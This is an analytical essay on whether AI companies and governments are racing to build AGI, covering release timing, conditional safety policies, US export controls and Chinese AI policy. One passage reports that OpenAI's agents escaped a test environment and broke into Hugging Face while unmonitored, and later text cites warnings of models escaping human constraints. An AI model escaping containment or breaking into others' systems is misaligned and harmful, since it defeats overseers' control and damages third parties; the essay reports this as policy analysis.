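New models often appear within days of one another. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Within days, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took the top place on a widely used ranking. Google also introduced Gemini 3.6 Flash. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports speculation that American companies hold back finished models to release when a competitor does. The timing of these releases is consistent with that speculation, but no public evidence confirms it.

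Nobody can train a frontier model in a week, so a company that answers a rival's launch that quickly must already have a model ready or nearly ready, and can change only the release date. The date in its plans on the day before the rival's launch would settle whether the company then moved its release forward in response or the two launches merely coincided.

Without such plans, clusters of releases are weak evidence that companies react to one another, because releases are now so frequent. Zhang and colleagues find that Anthropic's median frontier release came one week after a rival's, but chance could produce nearly the same figure. Their sample contains 62 frontier models released between March 2024 and April 2026, or about one every 13 days. If companies released models at random times at that average rate, half of all releases would come within about nine days of the previous one. Leaving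 out Anthropic's own models would lengthen that gap somewhat, but not enough to make one week unusual.

Companies can also release models at about the same time because of a common cause. If several companies receive a new generation of chips in the same quarter and each trains a model on them for four months, they will finish at about the same time even if none of them knows what the others are doing. Releases should follow chip deliveries if this is the cause, but should follow rivals' announcements, even those that come at an awkward time, if the companies are reacting to one another.

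A similar problem arises with Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that Anthropic disclosed on April 7, 2026. The model had found serious flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic restricted access to it. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI expanded its programme for giving trusted users access to hacking-related capabilities. But that programme had existed since February, and *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) concludes that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The two companies' models may instead have become dangerous in the same way at about the same time.

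The same paper records a clearer case. OpenAI reported that it had started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Neither customer demand nor a fall in the price of compute explains the timing. The rumour may have mattered partly because it suggested that the problem could now be solved, just as OpenAI's o1 had suggested that models that reason at length were feasible. Either way, OpenAI changed its work because of what others had apparently achieved. But this was one mathematical project, and it does not show that the company trains its main models faster when a rival gets ahead.

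### Hiring and testing

Meta responded to its rivals most clearly through hiring. After its Llama 4 models disappointed in the spring of 2025, it set up a superintelligence laboratory and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Karpf writes that Anthropic's competitors now offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay.

High pay for AI researchers is poor evidence of a race on its own. When the oil price rises, petroleum engineers' wages rise too, because every company wants more of them. Growing demand for AI could likewise raise the pay of a few hundred scarce researchers. But companies may also pay more to hire from a rival, because this brings in what the researchers learned there and weakens the rival. Comparing offers to equally able people inside and outside the leading companies could help separate these explanations. A large premium for a competitor's staff,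 or a rise in retention pay straight after a competitor's offers, would point to rivalry, but companies rarely publish such figures.

Safety testing raises the same difficulty. In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, answered that automation allowed a good balance between speed and thoroughness. He may be right, since software can run many tests in the time a person needs for one, and a modest update may need less study than a new model. But a company trying to launch before its rivals would also spend less time on testing and have the same reason to praise automation.

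Automation would shorten reviews by about the same amount whatever competitors were doing, whereas pressure from rivals would shorten them most when a competing launch was near. It would also matter whether OpenAI ran the same tests faster or dropped some. The public reports do not settle which pattern the reviews followed or whether any tests were dropped.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

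The companies' own policies contain more direct evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic state in them how a rival's conduct would change theirs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company releases a model that could help cause severe harm. Under the April 2025 version, if OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released such a model without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". To do so, it must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

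Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology. The conditions prevent two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other without limit, which would be the worst outcome. But they also tie OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of its least careful competitor. If one company has weak safeguards, every other company with the same rule could lower its own to just above that level, provided it judged the added risk to be small.

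A less noticed passage has a similar effect but requires no announcement. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from comparable models that other companies have already released. If criminals can get the same help elsewhere, a new model adds less danger, and weaker protection may seem enough.

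OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, still applied the framework and linked to the announcement of its April 2025 version.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that under its earlier policy, the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and argues that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

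The version in force since July 8, 2026 has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The two stricter commitments apply to models that cross the threshold for automating research. The table sets them beside OpenAI's clause.

| Company | Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | May relax its own safeguards in that area, under the three conditions |
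| Anthropic | It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delays development and release until it has a strong safety argument, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Matches or exceeds their protections, and delays until it can |
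| Anthropic | A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

Anthropic has not committed to a delay when competitors are close behind and at least one of them is careless. It says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in that case. This gap is important because no American company currently has a clear lead over the others.

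Of everything on the public record, these clauses come closest to showing that the companies react to one another. In them, two companies state that their caution depends on what their rivals do. A common cause, such as demand or cheaper chips, would give them no reason to make their rules conditional in this way. But they may also want to protect their revenue. As a company's revenue grows, it has more to lose by keeping a promise to pause, and its rivals' behavior gives it a respectable reason to drop that promise. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected heightened competition, but that statement is consistent with both motives.

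If Anthropic's rivals become more careful, its response would help to show which motive is stronger. Competition was the real obstacle to delaying if Anthropic then accepts delays that cost it sales, but not if it finds new reasons to avoid them. So far the policy mostly concerns the future. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while careless ones go ahead, "has not yet arisen".

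Employees say that competitive pressure already exists. In July 2026 more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", for an international framework that could slow development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Their testimony carries weight because they know how their employers make decisions. But it also suits those employers, because it gives them a reason to continue until governments act. OpenAI also helped to shape the petition's wording.

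### Competition over safety

The companies can reply that they compete to be trusted as well as to be first. A company whose model leaks a customer's data or breaks into other firms' systems loses business and invites regulation, so a reputation for safety has commercial value. On this account, rivalry can raise standards, since a company may respond to its competitors by becoming more careful.

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to that of its employees. Two months later OpenAI announced such arrangements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The order suggests that OpenAI was following Anthropic, but both companies also had a common reason to act. In July OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and pressure for outside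 inspection grew over the summer. If OpenAI was already negotiating with the evaluators before Anthropic's announcement, the incident is the better explanation.

OpenAI has also accepted delays and extra computing demands. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training after the break-in, a hold on its largest planned training run of this kind, and new monitoring that adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. A company that cared only about being first would have done less. Anthropic did not pause in response. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic maintained its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might make such a pause necessary. That response turned the episode into a comparison of safety records.

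Other evidence is less favourable to the reply. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators can restrain a company without government backing, since the company can withdraw their access and may later offer them jobs. He also notes that Amodei's worries did not lead him to delay Anthropic's plans to go public.

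Competition over safety has visibly affected who may inspect the companies, how closely they monitor their models and what they publish, but it has had much less effect on when they release new models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, about two weeks after announcing the pause. Within days Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

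## The United States and other governments outside China

The American government does not train frontier models, but it helps the companies that do, mainly by making data centres easier to build and restricting China's access to advanced chips. Since 2025 it has described this effort as a race that America must win, yet most of its measures do not require anyone to build AGI and provide little public money. Whether the government itself is racing depends more on how its actions would change if China fell behind or pulled ahead than on the language it uses.

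### What Washington has ordered and paid for

The most explicit call for a race came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China. The first recommendation in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

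The commission proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give their supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the American system for defence orders. A manufacturer of electrical transformers, for example, would have to fill an AI data centre's DX-rated order before a hospital's earlier, unrated one. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that AGI seemed to be where everyone was heading and that the United States had to be the "first mover". He said the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch.

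This proposal fits the definition of a race better than any other official American text, because it names both the capability and the need to get it first. But the commission can only advise. It proposed no budget, and Congress has not created the programme. The commission's next list, *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025), opens instead with a recommendation for a single agency to deal with China's evasion of export controls and sanctions.

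Donald Trump made "global AI dominance" federal policy within days of returning to office. His order gave officials 180 days to write an action plan (Federal Register, 2025), and they published it in July 2025 as "Winning the Race". At the launch, Trump said that America had started the AI race and was "going to win it" (Axios, *AI's global race in the dark*).

The plan lists more than 90 actions for federal agencies. It doesn't require any company to build anything, and it could not provide new money, which only Congress can do. Its introduction predicts an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once, which clearly amounts to transformative AI, but the plan does not set AGI as a goal. It says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits, which describes a contest for markets more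 than a contest to invent something first.

Trump signed three orders alongside the plan, one each on exports of American AI, ideological bias in the AI that government agencies use, and data centres, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders*. The data centre order covers projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, about as much as 80,000 American homes use. It eases federal rules for these projects and opens federal land to them, while the companies pay for the buildings and chips.

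The nearest thing to a public AI programme is the Genesis Mission of November 2025. Trump's order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Trump, 2025), declares that America is "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one platform for AI research. The department had 90 days to list the available computing power and data, and nine months to show a first working capability, according to Particle.news' *Trump Launches DOE-Led 'Genesis Mission' to Unite Federal Data and Supercomputing*.

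The order gave the department supercomputers to work with but, as Converge Digest pointed out, no budget. A month later, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia, signed memorandums of understanding to support the mission (Long, 2025, *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*). Such memorandums usually record an intention without committing anyone to deliver anything.

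The government has since funded AI for science. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a recent round of awards that includes 12 projects from the department's Office of Science. One applies AI to chemical separations and another to reasoning about what lies underground. Better AI for scientists may eventually speed up AI research too, but a government whose main aim was to build AGI first would be unlikely to start with projects like these.

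In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), changes vocabulary and provides no money or compute. According to Giella, it gives the new term the old legal definition of AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. Even a spam filter meets that definition. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition. In early December agencies were still using both terms. The new name is poor evidence that the government is pursuing superintelligence in the usual sense.

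### Caution and the American lead

Two other orders affect how fast American companies can develop AI. In one, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI. The order argues that leadership in AI will promote American "dominance across many domains".

The other order concerned early government access to powerful models. Trump called off the signing ceremony in May 2026, saying he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of" America's lead. He signed a revised version on June 2, according to the newsletter binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). Under that version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), companies may choose to give the government their most capable models 30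 days before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

Trump's remark is unusually direct evidence of a response to rivals, because he gave the American lead as the reason for dropping a precaution. It does not prove that the lead was the decisive reason, since companies had a commercial interest in a shorter wait and a president who wanted to please them could have said the same thing. Drafts of the order with officials' comments might show whether anyone estimated how far a 90-day wait would set the United States back against China.

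### Slowing a rival

Chip export controls are better evidence, because the government designed them to affect a rival's progress. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which makes compute scarce there. Suppose training a model takes 100,000 chips running for 100 days. A company with 20,000 of the same chips would need 500 days, even if it could divide the work perfectly. It could instead train a smaller model or find a method that needs fewer chips, so controls delay a capable rival and raise its costs without stopping it. They also limit how many copies of a finished model the rival can run.

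These rules would have little purpose without China, so they meet the test of response more easily than any figure for spending on data centres. But a government can slow its rival without trying to speed up its own AI development. A longer lead could give American companies time to make their models safer, though Washington has not required them to use the time that way, and the 30 days of early access it requests are voluntary.

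US rules on AI exports have changed direction several times. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled exports of some models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally remove most of the rule, including the control on weights, until November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm describes the controls since 2022 as expanding overall, "albeit in fits and starts".

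The regulation that removed the Diffusion Rule also tightened controls on remote access to American chips. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import these chips could often rent them in a third country. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore suspected of selling such access. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip power. An Nvidia H200 chip is rated at about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H200s, far fewer than a company needs to train a frontier model.

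Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this level have 90 days to obtain a licence. The regulation also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on. American companies are exempt from this requirement.

The Commerce Department has another aim that sometimes conflicts with this one. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), its statement on the regulation, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security also promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology". Every chip sold abroad serves that aim, but some may help a rival.

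### The sale of H200 chips to China

The US government most clearly put selling chips to China ahead of withholding them with the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip for training and running advanced models. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Trump said after a 2025 summit with Xi Jinping that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and the government eased its licensing policy in January 2026. The decision followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. The chips had to pass through the United States, which charged a 25% tariff on them.

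The U.S. government approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. All three develop their own AI models. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

Few of the chips arrived, mainly because of Beijing. Deliveries were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, after China began issuing its own import licences case by case. Each company was understood to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*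 (James, 2026).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Reuters reported in November that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval. Nvidia then said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

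How much allowing chip sales to China counts against a race depends on what the government thinks it is competing for. A government convinced that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world should not let its main rival buy the hardware to get there. Amodei makes this argument, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*. Huang answers that sales preserve American influence and that a ban could give Huawei, China's leading chip designer, a protected home market.

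Huang's argument works best for a long contest. Chinese companies can train models on H200s as soon as they install them, whereas lost sales might take years to weaken Huawei. Selling the chips is bad for the United States if AGI is two years away, but it may be good if the contest will last for decades and the prize is the world's chip market. The government's choice in January 2026 suggests that it did not expect the contest to be decided soon, or that it cared more about trade than about the outcome.

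Many legislators evidently want to deny China chips, which the White House has wanted only some of the time. On December 3, 2026, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, at a hearing titled "Protecting America's AI Advantage". The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that "our national security was jeopardized", and the leading Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asked why the government had let it happen (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang had already admitted that some Nvidia chips ended up in China (Gioino, 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*).

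### The Manhattan Project comparison

American AI development differs from the Manhattan Project in who controls the work, how secret it is, what it is for and who pays for it.

**State control.** The US Army ran the Manhattan Project. Private companies did much of the construction, but the government owned the factories they built and was the only possible user of the product. The chemical company DuPont built the reactors that made plutonium and took a fee of one dollar. In AI, the companies own the models and decide when to train and release them. Segal describes a dispute in late 2025 and early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, a leading developer, over how the Pentagon may use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain while American forces were using Anthropic's Claude to support operations in Iran.

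A race does not require state ownership, though. Private yards built many of the battleships in the Anglo-German naval race before the First World War, but the two governments ordered the ships and decided how many to build. By contrast, no part of the American government decides how many frontier models the companies train or how soon.

**Secrecy.** Most people who worked on the atomic bomb did not know what they were making, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. A 1946 law made information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in private. American AI companies guard their weights and methods only as trade secrets, and they sell access to their models around the world. "Winning the Race" encourages them to release open-weight models, and since November 2026 no federal export control has applied specifically to the weights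 of the most advanced closed models.

Information and models also cross the Pacific in both directions. A joint report from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. Nuclear secrets also leaked when Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb, but the American government had tried to prevent that. It has only begun to try to prevent similar transfers in AI.

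The Manhattan Project had a single goal, a working bomb, and a test in July 1945 showed that it had succeeded. Axios points out that nobody has defined the goal of the AI race as clearly. Even the commission that proposed an AGI programme was vague about what it should achieve. It defined AGI as AI "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, but added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. An AI that only matched a capable person would meet the first half of this definition and fail the second, so officials could argue for years over whether the programme had succeeded.

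At its peak in 1944, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American output, equivalent to $120 billion in today's economy of roughly $30 trillion a year. In fiscal 2025, the federal government put $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research, or about 0.01% of output. The four largest cloud providers planned to invest $325 billion that year, or about 1.1%, more than twice the Manhattan Project's peak share. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the federal one excludes military research and the cloud providers also build abroad and for purposes other than AI. Even so, the country is putting a larger share of its output into AI than it put into the bomb, and nearly all of it is private money spent in the hope of profit.

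The comparison also shows that a project's pace can depend only loosely on its rival's. The United States began work on the atomic bomb because it feared Germany would build one, but it kept working after Germany surrendered in May 1945. American AI companies might likewise keep their pace for some time if China dropped out, since they would still be competing with one another.

### Other governments

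Few other governments are trying to reach the frontier first. Segal counts 40 notable AI models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. He writes that the middle powers instead hope for an advantage in one part of the industry, such as chips, energy, data centres or talent, and expect using AI across their economies to matter at least as much as inventing it. Many of them also want "AI sovereignty", meaning control over the AI they depend on.

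| Government | Its own models | What it mainly seeks |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No state effort at the frontier; Google DeepMind is in London but has an American owner | Investment, access and a role in testing |
| European Union | Plans large shared computing sites that could train advanced models | Independence from American and Chinese suppliers |
| France | Backs Mistral, a private company that aims at the frontier but trails it | Independence, with much foreign investment |
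| Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Fund their own models, behind the frontier | Chips, data centres and a return on their capital |
| Japan | Supports domestic models | Wider use of AI, investment and a stronger chip industry |
| South Korea | Funds domestic models meant to come close to the frontier | Independence and sales of memory chips |
| India | Funds models for Indian languages and needs | Affordable access and independence |
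| Russia | Relies on the companies Sber and Yandex, with few advanced chips | Independence and military uses |

South Korea is following the frontier closely without trying to lead. In August 2025 its government chose five teams to build national models, with the aim of reaching at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. If the leaders speed up, South Korea has to speed up too, as a participant in a race would. But its stated aim is to avoid dependence, which it can do without being first.

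Europe's ambitions are larger, though its public spending is still modest compared with that of American companies. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed raising €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The same week, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France, most of it private and much of it from abroad. The British government promised in January 2025 to increase public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, mainly for researchers and public services. India's national programme, approved in 2024 with about $1.25 billion over five years, offers companies and researchers subsidised chips.

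The Gulf states have more money to spend but fewer other advantages. In 2025, the United Arab Emirates agreed to host a very large data-centre campus with American partners, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Humain. Both countries need American chips, and the November 2026 regulation restored the licence requirement for their group of countries, so Washington can decide how fast they build.

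Russia is the closest example of a government that talks about AI as a race but lacks the means to compete. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but sanctions have since cut the country off from most advanced chips. If recursive self-improvement needs vast amounts of compute and money, Segal expects the middle powers will never catch up. In that case, most of them would also be unable to stay independent and would have to choose whose AI to depend on.

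### Taiwan and the chip makers

Taiwan is a supplier. Its largest company, TSMC, manufactures the H200 and most of the world's other advanced AI chips. TSMC earns money whichever of its customers is ahead, so it doesn't depend on being first to AGI. The same is true of ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and of the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung, which make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Nvidia is close to this position. It trains some models, but makes most of its money selling chips to the competing companies, and it would like to sell to more of them in China.

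American rules, which apply to many chips made abroad with American technology, have nevertheless made chip manufacturers part of the effort to slow China. Morrison Foerster explains that a factory must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless it can show otherwise, and the November 2026 regulation reduced the ways it can show this when the chip's designer lacks official approval. TSMC therefore has to check for the American government who is really ordering a chip.

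Chip manufacturers also limit how fast everyone else can add compute. A frontier AI company can raise billions of dollars in a few weeks, but a chip factory takes years to build. If TSMC doubts that demand will last and builds two factories instead of four, American companies will have less compute several years later, no matter how much they are willing to pay by then.

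## Whether China is racing to AGI

American officials and companies often justify their haste by pointing to China, and much of that argument depends on whether China is trying to build AGI. Chinese leaders plainly want a strong AI industry. The dispute is over whether they want AGI in particular, and whether they care about getting it before the United States. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Zilan Qian says people who ask about this should first decide what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. She describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai, where the term is only a business buzzword. Party leaders, ministries, local governments and companies also use it in different senses and for different reasons.

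### The party leadership

China's main national policy on AI is "AI Plus", which the State Council, the country's cabinet, set out in detail in August 2025. It directs officials and companies to spread AI through science, industry, consumption and public administration, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House of Representatives committee that "the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI" (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). He thinks they want AI to be a general-purpose technology that makes many sectors more productive. In his account, China is racing instead to make models cheaper to run, to get more people to use them, and to build AI into physical products such as cars and robots.

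Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke had made a similar case in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in September 2025. They wrote that most of the government's influential advisers did not believe AGI was imminent and thought current methods were a promising but probably inadequate step towards it. In their account, China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and they saw no sign of a large Manhattan Project-style investment in it. The leaders wanted AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports.

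Some Chinese scholars defend this choice on its merits. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di contrasts practical systems that bring visible returns with American speculation about AGI, and compares today's AI boom to the dot-com bubble. According to *American Affairs*, perhaps the most influential view in China is that AI is a general-purpose technology, much like electricity.

Xi Jinping evidently expects AI to be transformative. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, delivered at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi (2026) placed AI alongside the steam engine, electricity and the internet. But steam and electricity changed the world by spreading through factories and homes over decades, and the Chinese achievements Xi listed, such as smart household devices and intelligent manufacturing, also put technology to use in those places. China's leaders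 may therefore be pursuing transformative AI without pursuing AGI.

The most detailed argument on the other side is *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group. It argues that spreading AI and advancing the frontier are two halves of one strategy, in which widespread use earns money and public support while breakthroughs make China independent of foreign technology. It quotes Xi telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The Chinese phrase refers to an early opening, so Xi did tell his colleagues that being early matters. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* writes that the meeting took place amid a growing sense in China that the United States intended to race towards AGI. Xi's urgency may have been partly a response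 to America, though he was talking about AI in general.

The Jamestown argument treats "applied AGI" as a national benchmark set by the August 2025 policy, but the passages it quotes concern AI agents, scientific models and companies built around AI. A government could want all of these without wanting a system that matches people at most cognitive tasks. SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025), from another American think tank, has a similar weakness. It calls China better organised than the United States to pursue AGI, partly because China is better organised to adopt AI, but China would need to be better organised for adoption under either explanation.

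### Half a sentence in the Five-Year Plan

The clearest official reference to AGI came in March 2026, in China's plan for 2026 to 2030. The plan encourages innovation in several kinds of AI and calls for efforts to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* (2026). According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the term had not appeared in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo session in 2023. If so, the AI Plus policy, issued seven months before the plan, did not use it, which is further evidence against the Jamestown reading.

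China's 15th Five-Year Plan mentions AGI cautiously, in less than half a sentence out of about 140 pages. Even a short phrase can matter, because Five-Year Plans influence budgets and officials' careers. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* takes the plan's word "explore" to mean that Beijing is not convinced that ever-larger models are the only route to more general AI, and may not want to tie national strategy to a contested idea. The plan also promotes industry-specific models alongside general ones, and gives robotics far more space than AGI.

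The phrase is even weaker evidence because the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", as opposed to software that does one job. An official who writes it may mean a machine that could replace most office workers, or a chatbot that can both translate and write code. English-speaking readers who see "AGI" assume the first meaning, but the rest of the plan fits the second at least as well.

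Later official statements have been more striking, but they concern AI's dangers more than China's ambitions. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to call AI "super intelligence" and to begin a dialogue on its risks and benefits. The American government uses that term for ordinary AI, so Xi's agreement to use it reveals little about China's goals.

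In November, *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026), an article in the party's theoretical journal *Qiushi*, went further. It said that frontier models had shown signs of escaping human constraints, and warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from human expectations and might even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. Some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean a "burst" of intelligence. The article, which may express the journal's own view, proposes international cooperation and does not call for slowing down.

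The *Qiushi* article makes it harder to claim that China's political elite has never heard of Good's 1965 argument about an intelligence explosion, but it does not show that the leadership wants to start one. Leaders who learn that a technology could kill everyone might rush to control it first or try to stop it, and the article recommends neither.

The party's wish for control is also ambiguous evidence. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that officials want AI they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy, which could make them wary of a machine able to act without them. But the Jamestown Foundation expects success in AGI to bring the technology under party rule. If so, the wish for control would give leaders a reason to want a Chinese AGI before a foreign one.

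### Ministries and local governments

China's ministries talk mostly about industrial output and keeping AI under control. In June 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told its officials to plan for both general and industry-specific models in order to upgrade every stage of manufacturing. At the legislature's annual session in March 2026, the head of the state planning agency repeated a forecast that AI-related industry would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030. The industry minister said that people must remain in control of AI, and the science minister briefly mentioned AI in a list of technologies that need more research. None of them announced a technical target, which a ministry with orders to reach AGI quickly would probably have set.

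Local governments use the term AGI much more freely. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science and education ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, focuses on agents with basic human cognitive abilities rather than on large language models. In 2023 the city promised to pool computing power from several cloud providers and explore "new paths toward AGI". Inner Mongolia and Anhui each held an AGI competition that December, and some Anhui winners could receive subsidies of several million dollars from the province if they moved there.

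According to the newsletter High Capacity, the same Beijing measures seem to use "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably. They offered support for chips, data and applications, with no hint of a radical change in society. Local officials also have their own reasons to attract companies that use a fashionable word. Their superiors judge them on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of a visit to the Shanghai conference where Xi spoke. An AGI competition that brings 20 start-ups to a provincial city helps with the first three, even if none of them can build AGI.

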